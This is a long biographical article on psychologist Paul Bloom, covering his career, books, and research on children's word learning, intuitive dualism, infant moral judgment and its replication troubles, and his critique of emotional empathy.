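# Paul Bloom: career, books and the turn to artificial intelligence

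## Education, university posts and honors

Paul Bloom (born 1963) is a Canadian-American psychologist who studies how children and adults make sense of the world. He is a professor at the University of Toronto and professor emeritus at Yale, and he edits *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that covers all of cognitive science. General readers know him mostly for *Against Empathy* (2016), which criticizes emotional empathy, or feeling what another person feels. The book helps explain why people now ask him about artificial intelligence. Chatbots answer unhappy people in words that sound caring, and Bloom had already spent years asking what empathy is good for. In Social Science Bites' *Paul Bloom on Empathy* (2026), a podcast interview with David Edmonds, he said that AI company could be a "godsend" for old people who have nobody, but he worried that it would keep young people from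 learning what loneliness teaches, such as when to apologize and when to listen. He called his view unsettled.

### McGill and MIT

Bloom comes from Montreal and earned his first degree, in psychology, at McGill University. He worked there with John Macnamara, according to the Swiss Jacobs Foundation's profile *2017 Klaus J. Jacobs Research Prize Recipient Prof. Paul Bloom* (2017). Macnamara was a psychologist of language who wrote about how children learn the names of things. In 1999 Bloom, the linguist Ray Jackendoff and the psychologist Karen Wynn edited a volume of essays in Macnamara's honor.

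Bloom earned his doctorate in the Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The library record for his thesis, *Semantic structure and language development* (1990), lists Susan Carey as the only advisor. Carey studies which concepts infants start out with and how children acquire others, such as exact number. The US National Academy of Sciences gave her an Atkinson Prize for 2020, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Carey, Aslin Receive NAS Atkinson Prize* credits her with "revolutionizing the study of the origins of cognition".

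Steven Pinker, the psychologist who wrote *The Language Instinct*, also helped train Bloom, though the extent of his role is harder to establish. Neurotree's *Paul Bloom*, an entry in a user-edited academic genealogy, lists both Carey and Pinker as graduate mentors and places Pinker at Harvard. The Harvard affiliation is probably a mistake, since Bloom's degree is from MIT and Pinker taught there at the time, moving to Harvard years later. According to the Jacobs Foundation profile, Bloom did his doctoral work at MIT with both of them. This is decent support for calling Pinker a mentor, but not a thesis advisor, a role the MIT record gives to Carey alone.

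### Arizona, Yale and Toronto

Bloom taught at the University of Arizona from 1990 to 1999, first as an assistant professor and then as an associate professor. Carnegie Council's *Paul Bloom* also lists a lectureship at Brandeis University before he moved to Yale, and visiting posts in British Columbia and Korea, but gives no dates for them. Bloom was still studying language, and he edited a collection of readings on how children acquire it and then, with three colleagues, a book on how people talk about space.

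He moved to Yale in 1999 and stayed for more than twenty years. In 2011 the university named him Brooks and Suzanne Ragen Professor, an endowed chair he still holds as emeritus. MIT Press published his first book as sole author, *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words*, in 2000. It won an Award for Excellence from the Association of American Publishers, according to Hachette Book Group's *Paul Bloom*. Trade publishers have released every book since, and his subjects have moved beyond language to religion and art, then pleasure, then morality.

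Several of the graduate students Neurotree lists under Bloom at Yale went on to work, as he does, where psychology and philosophy overlap. David Pizarro studies moral judgment. Deena Skolnick Weisberg won a conference prize in 2007 for work on the origins of children's imaginary companions.

In 2021 Bloom joined the psychology department at the University of Toronto. His staff page there, *Paul Bloom*, lists his research interests as pleasure, morality, religion, fiction and art. He also has a cross-appointment in philosophy, in both the St. George campus department and the graduate department, according to the philosophy department's *Paul Bloom* page.

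The table sets his main posts beside the books. He is sole author of seven; "ed." marks those he edited or co-edited.

| Year | Post | Book |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Doctorate at MIT; University of Arizona | |
| 1994 | | *Language Acquisition: Core Readings* (ed.) |
| 1996 | | *Language and Space* (ed.) |
| 1999 | Yale University | *Language, Logic, and Concepts* (ed.) |
| 2000 | | *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words* |
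| 2003 | Co-editor, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* | |
| 2004 | | *Descartes' Baby* |
| 2010 | | *How Pleasure Works* |
| 2011 | Ragen chair at Yale | |
| 2013 | | *Just Babies* |
| 2016 | | *Against Empathy* |
| 2021 | University of Toronto | *The Sweet Spot* |
| 2023 | | *Psych* |

Bloom told Social Science Bites that he often wonders whether the title of *Against Empathy* was the best thing he ever did or the worst. The title made the book famous, but it can also lead people to think he objects to kindness, which he does not. *The Sweet Spot*, published five years later, is about what pain and suffering contribute to a happy life, in the broadest sense of happiness.

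### Editing *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

Unlike most scientific journals, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* publishes an article together with accepted commentaries from other specialists and the author's reply. Its editors first send a submission to referees, as other journals do. If the paper looks suitable, they circulate it to a large number of specialists in different fields, some of whom the author may suggest. Those specialists write short commentaries that criticize the paper, reinterpret it or add to it, and the author replies. The journal calls this system Open Peer Commentary and describes it in *BBS volume 36 issue 3 cover and front matter*. Researchers usually call the paper under discussion the "target article".

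Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, founded the journal and ran it for 25 years. Barbara Finlay, Bloom and Jeffrey Gray took over from him in 2003. In their opening note, *Message from the new editors* (2003), they said they wanted papers presenting a new theory that draws together results from several fields and is "bold enough to ignite controversy". They promised to judge manuscripts only on scientific and scholarly quality, and ruled out boycotts and any other censorship on non-academic grounds.

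Much of the note was about the journal's administration. The central office had moved, staff had changed, and a large backlog had built up over two years. The editors said they had nearly cleared it, and estimated that a paper could now go from first submission through revision, commentary and reply in under twelve months. They also thought papers were getting too many commentaries. Thirty or forty on one paper showed a wide range of opinion, but were hard for anyone to get through, so the editors planned to print about twenty and allow more comment online. That limit seems not to have lasted, as the publisher's current description of *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* gives a range of 20 to 40 per article.

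Bloom still edits the journal, more than two decades on. Social Science Bites introduced him as its editor in January 2026, and the publisher's page also lists him, although it still places him at Yale, which he left in 2021. The University of Toronto calls him co-editor. The journal covers far more than child psychology, and its stated range runs from molecular neurobiology to artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind.

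### The Yale course and *Psych*

Yale gave Bloom the Lex Hixon Prize for teaching in the social sciences in 2004. Students nominate candidates for the college's teaching prizes and a faculty committee chooses the winners, according to the Yale Daily News report on the 2013 prizes. In 2007, Yale picked his Introduction to Psychology for Open Yale Courses, which puts recorded lectures online for free. The course was one of the first of the forty that Yale selected and one of the most popular, according to Edge, a website where scientists discuss their work.

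*Psych: The Story of the Human Mind* (2023) grew out of those lectures and surveys the whole discipline for people who have never studied it. Bloom starts with early researchers, including Ivan Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at a signal, and B. F. Skinner, who shaped the behavior of pigeons with rewards. He then covers how memory can change, emotion, and the problem of consciousness. According to the publisher's summary on Akademibokhandeln's *Psych* page, the questions he tries to answer include how a three-pound brain gives rise to intelligence and experience, whether Freud was right about forbidden desires, and what disgust, gratitude and shame are for.

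Cal Flyn, an editor at the recommendations site Five Books, put *Psych* among the notable psychology books of 2023. The site's *Books by Paul Bloom* calls it "perfect for the curious layman or a switched-on school leaver" considering a psychology degree. The economist Tyler Cowen, who interviewed Bloom in May 2024 for Conversations with Tyler's *Paul Bloom on the Psychology of Children*, said he had enjoyed all of Bloom's books and told listeners they could read every one. Because this praise comes from people who recommend books to the public, it is good evidence that *Psych* works as an introduction, but weaker evidence of how specialists rate its handling of their fields.

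Cowen also praised *Small Potatoes*, a newsletter that Bloom had recently started. Some of the newsletter continues his teaching. The Leigh Bureau speakers' agency page *Paul Bloom* lists a *Small Potatoes* piece with 19 bits of advice for teachers, along with an essay for *The New Yorker* on AI and loneliness.

### Honors

Bloom's first major award was the Stanton Prize, which he won in 2002. The Society for Philosophy and Psychology gives it to a young scholar in either field who has begun to make significant contributions to research across the two and has taken an active part in the society. The Jacobs Foundation profile dates Bloom's prize to 2003, but the society's own *Prizes* page lists the philosopher Jesse Prinz for that year. Jonathan Phillips, one of Bloom's former Yale students, won the prize in 2021.

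Bloom joined the executive committee of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 1991, a year after finishing his doctorate. He served until 1994, returned for a second term from 2002 to 2005, and then became president for 2005–06. The society's *Past Presidents* lists two people from earlier in his career who held the office before him, Carey in 1984 and Harnad in 1987.

In 2006 the American Psychological Society, now the Association for Psychological Science, made Bloom a fellow for sustained contributions to the science. He received the William James Book Award in 2011. Universities that invited him to lecture or visit include Chicago (2002), Johns Hopkins (2007–08) and Princeton (2015). He gave the Nijmegen Lectures in the Netherlands in 2006.

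Bloom's largest award by far is the Klaus J. Jacobs Research Prize, which he won in 2017 for his work on how moral judgment begins in babies and develops through childhood. According to the Jacobs Foundation's page *The Klaus J. Jacobs Research Prize*, the prize honors researchers in any discipline who make significant contributions to the study of learning and development, or who aim to improve the lives of children and young people. A jury of scientists from several fields picks the winner. Bloom's prize was one million Swiss francs for research, about $1.03 million at the time, according to the foundation's 2017 announcement, though accounts usually put it at $1 million. The foundation presented the award in Zurich that December, alongside a separate prize for War Child, a Dutch charity that works with children in conflict zones.

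Bloom planned to spend the money on studying how babies understand wrongs that involve no physical act. He told Yale's student newspaper that he wanted to know when babies understand that deceiving someone is wrong, and when they understand that failing to act can be wrong too. According to the foundation's profile, the studies would start with 12-month-olds.

Since *Psych*, Bloom has also received the 2025 Stephen P. Stich Award for Career Achievement in Moral Psychology. Stich is a philosopher who did much to make moral psychology a field shared by philosophers and psychologists, and he founded the Moral Psychology Research Group in 2003. The award's page credits Bloom with seven books and gives *Psych* as the latest. He has so far discussed AI in articles and interviews but has not written a book about it.

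## How children understand words, minds and objects

Bloom's research began with language. In one of his first papers, *Natural language and natural selection*, Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that the human capacity for grammar evolved through ordinary natural selection because it helped our ancestors communicate. They called their goal of showing this "incredibly boring", since nobody disputes that echolocation in bats evolved the same way. The paper was a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which Bloom later edited.

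Pinker and Bloom thought they needed to argue that language evolved by natural selection because two very influential people doubted it. They agreed with the linguist Noam Chomsky that children are born with a capacity for grammar, but he suggested that this capacity might have come from unknown physical laws of growth or from having a bigger brain. The evolutionary theorist Stephen Jay Gould also suspected that language was a side effect of something else.

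Gould and the biologist Richard Lewontin had made the general argument in 1979, using St Mark's basilica in Venice as an example. The basilica has mosaics in its spandrels, the tapering triangles between the arches that hold up the dome. Putting a dome on rounded arches always creates these triangles, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the triangles for them. Gould and Lewontin warned that some traits of living things may likewise be by-products.

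Pinker and Bloom replied that this explains the triangle but not the mosaic. Their test for natural selection requires that a trait show complex design for some function and that no other process can account for that complexity. The eye passes because it has a lens, an opening that adjusts to the light and a sensitive layer exactly where the image comes into focus, and a general law of growth would almost never produce all of these together. Selection can produce them, because animals that see slightly better tend to leave more offspring. A by-product can do a simple job without further change, as when a wading bird uses its wings to cut the glare on the water while it fishes, but it would take selection to turn a sunshade into a wing that flies.

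Pinker and Bloom argued that grammar, too, is an adaptation. It turns a structured thought (who did what to whom, and when) into a series of sounds, since a speaker can only make one sound after another. Word order separates "man bites dog" from "dog bites man", and verb endings place an event in time. Critics had argued that some grammatical rules look arbitrary and so could not be adaptations. Pinker and Bloom answered that any code needs arbitrary conventions, which are useful as long as everyone shares them.

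This theory is an inference from design, and there are no fossils of half-formed grammars to test it against. Pinker later wrote in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche* that the theory might seem to be anyone's first guess but had proved controversial.

### Words and what speakers mean

Bloom believes in a specialized capacity for grammar but not in one for words. In *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words* (2000), he estimates that a typical 17-year-old English speaker knows over 60,000 words, and argues that children learn them using abilities they already have for other purposes. Masahiko Minami's review, *How Children Learn the Meanings of Words by Paul Bloom*, lists the main ones as inferring other people's intentions, acquiring concepts and appreciating sentence structure.

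When children see a spoon and an unfamiliar gadget and someone asks them for the "dax", most hand over the gadget. One explanation is that they have a built-in rule that each thing has only one name. Bloom's explanation is that they think about the speaker, and infer that someone who wanted the spoon would have said "spoon". A third possibility is that they just find the new object more interesting.

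The best-known evidence for Bloom's view is an experiment he published with Lori Markson in *Nature* in 1997. It was about "fast mapping", or learning something about a word from one or a few encounters. Susan Carey, Bloom's thesis advisor, had introduced the term with Elsa Bartlett in 1978, after a study where teachers asked three-year-olds to fetch "the chromium one", meaning an olive-green tray. A week or so later, 8 of the 19 children could pick out the color, but the control group did not do significantly worse, according to Amanda Holland's doctoral thesis, which reviews this research.

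Markson and Bloom tested whether fast mapping was specific to words. According to Holland, the participants were 47 three-year-olds, 48 four-year-olds and 48 adults, who each played a measuring game with ten objects, six of them unfamiliar. During the twenty-minute session, the experimenter called one unfamiliar object a "koba" three times, without drawing attention to the word. Half the participants also heard that another object was "the thing my uncle gave to me". The other half saw the experimenter put a sticker on an object.

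Different groups were tested immediately, a week later or a month later. Guessing among the six unfamiliar objects would be right about 17 percent of the time. Across the ages and delays, between 55 and 93 percent of participants remembered which object was the koba, and between 62 and 100 percent remembered which one came from the uncle. Neither kind of memory declined significantly over the month. Memory for the sticker did decline significantly, and after a month only the adults still performed better than chance on it.

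Markson and Bloom concluded that they had evidence against a dedicated system for learning words, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, that good memory for new words is not evidence of such a system. Children can remember a casually mentioned fact about as well as a casually mentioned word. The sticker result also shows that they don't simply remember everything they see and hear.

But learning a word involves more than remembering it. In 2000 Sandra Waxman and Amy Booth taught 48 four-year-olds either that an object was called a koba or that the experimenter had got it from an uncle. The children who learned the word applied it to other objects of the same kind and to no others, while those who learned the fact showed no such pattern. Waxman and Booth concluded that words and facts involve different processes, even if children remember both. Bloom and Markson published a two-page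 reply in 2001, *Are there principles that apply only to the acquisition of words?*

The comparison was not quite fair, though, because "koba" names a kind of thing, while being a gift from an uncle is a fact about one particular object. A child who doesn't extend that fact to other objects is being sensible. In *Get Your Facts Right*, Holland, Mather and colleagues (2016) added a fact that could plausibly hold for a whole kind, "it's from a place called Modi". Sixty-one children aged three and four reached the final test. Those who had learned this fact or a name were significantly more likely to extend it systematically to similar objects than those who had heard about the uncle. This objection to Bloom looks weaker than it did in 2000.

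Markson and Bloom's evidence that the memory lasts a month is now the less certain part of their study. In 2012, Haley Vlach and Catherine Sandhofer found that neither three-year-olds nor adults retained fast-mapped names over the long term. Holland, Simpson and Riggs (2015), in *Young children retain fast mapped object labels*, then tested 354 children aged three and four. After five minutes the children remembered new words for objects, colors, shapes and textures at rates better than chance, but after a week they did so only for objects. Small changes in procedure seem to make a large difference, and Markson and Bloom's figures are probably near the upper limit of what children can do.

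As for Bloom's larger claim, much of the field has moved toward general-purpose learning, but not necessarily toward his version of it. Samuelson and McMurray (2017), in *What does it take to learn a word*, attribute word learning to "simple, content-free processes" working together, which is very different from a child reasoning about what a speaker has in mind. Gleitman and Trueswell (2018), in *Easy Words*, still defend a specialized stage. On their account, children slowly learn a first set of words by pairing them with what they see, then use these words to build a faster procedure that relies on grammar and is used only for language.

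### Natural-born dualists

If children learn words by thinking about other people's minds, they must already have some idea of what a mind is. In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), Bloom argues that children are dualists from the start, meaning that they think of minds, or souls, as separate from bodies. He also set out the argument in *Natural-Born Dualists* (2004), a talk published by Edge.

The argument starts from adult common sense. Most people feel that they occupy their bodies, not that they are their bodies, and they talk about "my brain" much as they talk about "my car". They easily follow a film in which a teenager wakes up in an adult's body, or Homer's story of sailors turned into pigs.

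Bloom thinks people begin to separate body and soul in infancy, because babies understand objects and people in two different ways. He grants that people could instead learn the split, which he finds perfectly plausible, since children hear stories about souls, many get some religious training, and everyone has dreams. His evidence about objects comes from studies that time how long babies look at something, on the assumption that they look longer at what surprises them. They look longer when an object stays in midair after its support has gone. Five-month-olds who see two objects go behind a screen, one after the other, look longer if the screen drops to show one object or three. With people, babies respond to faces and emotions, and before their first birthday they expect others to pursue goals.

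Bloom admits that a baby could have separate systems for understanding bodies and minds without being a dualist, who thinks of the two as separate things, so he adds evidence from older children. When his son Max was six, Bloom asked him what the brain does. Max said that it handled seeing, hearing and solving problems, but not dreaming or loving his brother, which he described as "what I do". Bloom reports that experiments have found similar answers typical at that age. Children who learn about the brain seem to treat it as a tool that the person uses, like a calculator.

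His other main example is a study by the psychologists Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund, who told young children a story in which an alligator eats a mouse. The children mostly understood that the dead mouse's brain no longer worked and that the mouse would never need the bathroom again. But when asked about its mind, such as whether it was still thinking about the alligator or wanted to go home, more than half said yes. Adults said yes less often, which counts against the theory that people simply pick up belief in an afterlife as they grow up.

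Bloom rejects dualism. He says that mental life comes from the brain and that there are no immaterial souls. The book's title refers both to the philosopher René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct, and to Bloom's view that people are bodies without souls, like the doll in a story about Descartes. According to the story, which circulated after his death, Descartes traveled with a mechanical copy of his dead daughter Francine until a horrified ship's captain threw it overboard.

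### Religion as an accident

In *Is God an Accident?*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, Bloom (2005) uses dualism to explain why belief in gods and spirits is so widespread. He first argues against two older theories. One is that religion comforts people who fear death and misfortune. Bloom replies that a comforting idea only comforts those who already believe it, and that in many societies the spirits are stupid or malevolent. The other is that religion holds groups together. He says shared rituals may well do that, but it is not clear why they would have to involve gods or an afterlife.

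Bloom, like several other cognitive scientists, thinks religious belief is a by-product of the two systems found in babies. Because people think of minds and bodies separately, they can imagine a mind with no body, such as a god or a ghost, and can imagine surviving death. They also see purpose where there is none. Adults who watch a film of moving triangles and circles describe bullies and victims. Four-year-olds say that clouds are "for raining", and children asked why some rocks are pointy prefer the answer that animals can scratch themselves on them. This makes it easy to think that somebody made the world. Bloom accepts that people learn the details of their religion, such as the Garden of Eden, but he thinks the themes common to religions don't have to be taught.

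Bloom's view that belief in spirits is a by-product is reasonably consistent with his 1990 argument against treating language as one. He calls the systems for understanding objects and people adaptations. He thinks belief in spirits arises when these systems misfire, and he sees no function that it evolved to serve.

The main objection is that people can believe in spirits without being born dualists. *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods* (Barlev and Shtulman, 2021) reviews research on how children and adults think about gods, souls, the afterlife and bodily duplication, and concludes that children connect minds with bodies from the beginning. Young children tend to imagine religious beings with bodies, and learn the idea of a bodiless god only slowly, through teaching. On this view, ghosts and gods are popular because they are counterintuitive, which makes them interesting to talk about and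 easy to pass on.

Evidence from outside the United States also counts against Bloom's view that dualism is everyone's starting point. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues asked people in six populations, including non-Western societies, about life after death. As in the mouse study, people were more willing to say that knowledge and desires continue than that bodily functions do. But most people gave mostly non-dualist answers, and the answers about both categories were mostly negative, so the difference between them doesn't by itself show that everyone starts out as a dualist. Other cross-cultural work gives his view more support. Bloom and several colleagues showed ambiguous animations to children in Canada and on a remote Fijian island, and in both places some children were inclined from early on to see a mind switching bodies.

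The psychologist Iris Berent has suggested a way to keep part of Bloom's theory. In *How to Tell a Dualist?* (2023), she proposes that dualism is a real tendency, but that other intuitions can override it, especially psychological essentialism, the belief that things have a hidden nature or history that makes them what they are. Her participants judged which traits would appear in a replica of a person's body and which would appear in the afterlife. They thought knowledge, such as knowing good from bad, was more likely than sensations or emotions to appear in the afterlife, but not in the replica. They also expected inborn traits to appear in the afterlife, which essentialism predicts and dualism does not. Berent's proposal would explain why people's answers are so inconsistent, but a tendency this easily overridden cannot explain as much about religion as Bloom wanted it to.

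### Forgeries and security blankets

Essentialism is the main idea of *How Pleasure Works* (2010), in which Bloom argues that the pleasure we take in something depends on what we believe it really is, not only on how it looks, tastes or feels.

Bloom opens with the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, who owned a painting he believed to be by Vermeer but which the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren had painted. After the war the authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing to the forgery. Göring was reportedly devastated when he found out, although the painting looked exactly as it had before.

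Bloom thinks money and status only partly explain why our pleasure in a painting changes when we learn it is a forgery. A fake is worth less and impresses nobody, but Bloom, drawing on the philosopher Denis Dutton, also treats a painting as the result of a performance. Part of what we admire is what the artist did, and copying another painter's style three centuries later is a different and usually lesser achievement. Learning that a picture is a forgery changes our beliefs about how it was made, and our pleasure changes with them.

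Small children know little about the art market, so they are useful for testing whether this concern with history is more than snobbery. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children a machine that seemed to copy objects. The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes the machine as a conjurer's cabinet and gives the children's ages as three to six. Children who had an attachment object, such as a blanket or soft toy that they slept with every night, were less willing to accept an identical replacement for it than other children were for a favorite toy.

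The second experiment used objects the children had no history with. This helps address the possibility that a child might prefer an old blanket just for its smell and doubt that any machine could copy it. The children often valued an object that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an exact copy, but had no such preference when the original was valuable for another reason. It seems that even young children can care about who owned an object, apart from anything they can see or feel in it.

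The machine later gave Bloom another way to study dualism. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?* (2012), Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom appeared to copy a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. Hood described the apparatus in HuffPost as two metal boxes covered in dials, lights and switches. Most of the children thought the second hamster had the first one's physical traits, such as a broken tooth. According to Scientific American, about half thought the second hamster lacked the first one's memories, and this rose to about 70 percent when the experimenters introduced the original by name. The results give Bloom some support, since children thought a mind was harder to copy than a body. But about half of them did not make this distinction when the hamster was unnamed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that all children start out as dualists.

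### Suffering by choice

If pleasure depends on what we think is happening to us, pain might too. *The Sweet Spot* (2021) asks why people seek out pain and fear, for example by eating painfully hot chilies, sitting in saunas or watching terrifying films. Bloom borrows the term "benign masochism" from the psychologist Paul Rozin for the enjoyment of pain or fear that a person knows to be harmless. He gives several reasons people enjoy it: relief feels good after pain, intense sensation can stop them from brooding about themselves, and finding out how much they can take is satisfying.

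Bloom's more ambitious claim is that people also want things other than pleasure, including meaning and a sense of being good, and that suffering is often part of getting them. People climb mountains and raise children even though not every hour is fun. Training for a marathon matters to people partly because it is hard, and a pill that gave them the same fitness overnight would take away much of the point. As with the forgery, people value the result partly because of how it came about.

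Bloom limits his argument to suffering that people choose, or accept as part of something they have chosen. He is skeptical of the popular idea that terrible events usually make people stronger or kinder, and he does not think illness or the death of a child is good for anyone. Chosen and unchosen suffering are not always easy to separate, since a parent chooses to have a child but not the particular troubles that follow. Some people also find meaning in misfortunes they would never have chosen. Bloom answers that finding value in a misfortune does not make it worth having.

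## Moral judgment in babies and the argument against empathy

In the 2000s Bloom, Karen Wynn and their graduate student Kiley Hamlin studied whether babies, who already expect other people to pursue goals, prefer those who help others reach their goals to those who get in the way. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, published in *Nature* in 2007, reported that babies do. The paper became the best-known evidence that morality begins before language, but a much larger study has since failed to replicate the result.

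### Helpers and hinderers

In the helper-hinderer experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap in front of a small stage with a hill on it. A wooden disc with big eyes, the climber, goes part of the way up, then twice tries the steep stretch and slides back. On the third try, a triangle, also with eyes, comes up from behind and pushes the climber to the top. In another scene, a square comes down from above and pushes the climber to the bottom. The baby watches both scenes repeatedly until it starts to lose interest. Then an experimenter holds out the triangle and the square and notes which one the baby reaches for. For some babies the square is the helper, to control for a preference for triangles.

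Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 of the six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, all 12 would pick the helper about once in 4,000 experiments.

To check whether babies simply liked things that push upward, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed other babies the same pushes with a climber that had no eyes and never moved by itself. These babies had no reliable preference. The researchers also tried a neutral character that neither helped nor hindered. At each age, seven out of eight babies chose the helper over the neutral character, and seven out of eight chose the neutral character over the hinderer. Babies seemed both to like the helper and to dislike the hinderer.

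The researchers claimed to have found only one ingredient of moral judgment. The baby has nothing to gain from what happens on the hill, and they call the baby "an unaffected, unrelated (and therefore unbiased) third party" in a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes in *Origins of morality puppet show style*.

Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). In the original show, the climber bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top, and babies may just like bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015), Hamlin attributed the different results to the climber's eyes. The original climber looked uphill, toward its goal, while Scarf's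 had loose pupils, which could make its goal harder for babies to recognize. In Hamlin's new experiments, the babies' preference for the helper depended on where the climber was looking, and bouncing did not explain it.

### ManyBabies 4

Other laboratories were getting mixed results. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reported a study of 32 babies, run with detailed advice from Hamlin. Exactly half of the babies chose the helper.

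The largest test so far is ManyBabies 4, part of a series in which infant laboratories around the world run the same study. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, reported it in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months, and the analysis included 567 of them. The babies watched standardized videos instead of a live show. About 49 percent preferred the helper. Other babies saw a lifeless object in place of the climber, and about 56 percent of them preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

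Michael Frank, a psychologist who took part in the study, considered what might have gone wrong in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), on the blog Babies Learning Language. The original result and the later ones that agreed with it could have been false positives, or something in the displays other than helping could have produced them. He thought bad measurement in the new study was less likely, because it was done carefully and its sample was big enough to detect a much smaller effect than the original. But all the babies in it saw the same set of videos, which may have been poor. Some people have suggested that the action was too fast. Frank wanted to keep open both explanations, a problem with the earlier results or with the new videos, but he admitted that the second was not very comforting, since experts had worked together to design a version that would work and it didn't.

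Babies may evaluate others, but if they show it only under conditions that specialists can't specify in advance, the hill experiment is weak evidence that they do.

Hamlin has kept working on the question, and Frank praised her openness to a result that casts doubt on her earlier work. In January 2026 she discussed how to reconcile that result with her newer findings in *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate. According to the episode's notes, she has also struggled lately to repeat classic findings in the laboratory, though not online.

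In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, showed five-day-old babies two looping videos side by side. In one, a grey ball pushed another up a slope it had been trying to climb, and in the other it pushed the ball down. The newborns looked at the helping for about 46 seconds on average and at the hindering for about 30, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. Looking times did not differ significantly when the ball being pushed was inert. In a repeat with 18 more newborns, 14 also looked longer at the helping. The team tested 90 newborns in all, according to UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*.

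A five-day-old can't have learned much about helping, so this would be strong evidence for an inborn sensitivity if other laboratories can replicate it. But the groups were small, and the repeat left out the inert ball because Geraci moved universities and lost access to newborns. The team also assumes that a long look here means preference, but it could mean surprise. Geraci and colleagues say it is still an open question whether babies' earliest responses are moral at all.

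Looking may still be a better measure than reaching, which gives each baby a single all-or-nothing choice. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, a 2026 paper, reports that 11-month-olds did look more at helpers, in a scene where a character has lost a ball rather than one involving a hill. *The Study of Early Social Evaluation* offers a broader defense, citing research on how babies and toddlers respond to physical harm, comforting and the sharing of resources. That research supports the general idea of early social evaluation more than it supports the 2007 result.

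Bloom discussed replication in general on Clearer Thinking's *What do we know about psychology that matters?* (2025), where he said that some of psychology is shaky but that distrusting all of it would be an overreaction. He also said he prefers big effects that show up in a handful of people to subtle ones that take 10,000 people and fancy statistics to detect. The helper-hinderer experiment looked like the kind of study he prefers, since 26 of 28 babies chose the same way. Its later history is a reason to trust big effects in small groups less than he does.

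### *Just Babies*

In *Just Babies: The Origins of Good and Evil* (2013), Bloom argues that people are born with the beginnings of morality, including some ability to tell kind actions from cruel ones, some concern for others' pain, a basic sense of fairness, and a wish to see good behavior rewarded and bad behavior punished.

One of his examples is a one-year-old boy who watched a puppet show in which one puppet gave a ball back and another ran off with it. Afterward each puppet had a treat in front of it, and the experimenter asked the boy to take one away. He took the treat from the puppet that had run off with the ball, then leaned over and smacked that puppet on the head.

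Bloom thinks this inborn morality is narrow, because babies favor people who seem to belong to their own group. By three months, they tend to look longer at faces of the race they see most often, although babies in Israel who regularly saw both Black and white faces had no such preference. Ten-month-olds prefer to take a toy from someone who speaks their family's language. Bloom thinks babies are born ready to divide people into "us" and "them" but learn from those around them where to draw the line, so he doesn't conclude that they are born racist.

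Children's sense of fairness is also lopsided, in that small children object to unfairness mostly when they are the ones losing out. In *Anti-equality* (2014), Mark Sheskin, Bloom and Wynn offered children choices about how many tokens they and another child would get. Five- and six-year-olds would give up some of their own tokens to make sure the other child got fewer than they did.

Bloom argues that a decent adult morality needs more than babies have. Nobody is born believing that slavery is wrong or that strangers abroad matter as much as neighbors. Bloom thinks people came to these beliefs partly through stories and customs that brought them closer to outsiders, and above all through reasoning. People who have to justify their conduct to others need reasons that apply to everybody, and those reasons may force them to accept conclusions they don't like. Bloom is arguing against psychologists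 such as Jonathan Haidt, who hold that people mostly use moral reasoning to justify what they already feel.

The failure of ManyBabies 4 mainly damages Bloom's claim that babies judge how strangers treat each other, because the evidence for it comes mostly from the hill experiment and related puppet shows, many of them by the same group. The claim that babies want wrongdoers punished also rests largely on babies choosing between puppets. Some of his evidence on favoritism uses puppets too, but the work on faces and languages doesn't. The argument about reason barely depends on babies, because people would still have extended their moral concern by reasoning even if newborns had no moral sense. But Bloom would then lose the more hopeful part of his theory, that people are born with something good for reasoning to build on.

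### What Bloom has against empathy

*Just Babies* treats feeling for others as one of morality's starting points. In *Against Empathy* (2016), Bloom argues that one form of it is a bad guide for adults. He told Social Science Bites that people use "empathy" to mean three different things. Some mean kindness, and he thinks the world could use a lot more of that. Psychologists also speak of cognitive empathy, or working out what someone thinks or feels. Bloom considers it morally neutral because it can help a friend choose a present or a bully find the most hurtful thing to say. He objects to emotional empathy, the sharing of feelings, but only as a basis for moral decisions. He thinks it's a great part of novels, sport, sex and having children.

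Bloom compares emotional empathy to a spotlight, which lights up whatever it points at and leaves everything else dark. It tends to point at people who are nearby, attractive, or of our own race, nationality or religion. He told Social Science Bites that he knows a stranger's life in Africa is worth as much as his neighbor's, but that the neighbor is the one who waves to him. He added that researchers disagree about whether distance itself matters or only the anonymity of faraway people.

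Emotional empathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) asked people to give money toward treatment for sick children. People gave about as much for one child as for eight. When they also saw a name, an age and a photograph, they gave much more to the single child than to the group. A person can feel one child's fear, but can't feel eight times as much for eight children, and certainly not a million times as much for a million.

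We can't feel for the people a policy would save, because nobody knows who they are. Bloom imagines a vaccination program that saves some children every year but makes one little girl fatally ill. Everyone can picture her and her parents. If the program stops, other children will die, but nobody will be able to say which ones it would have saved.

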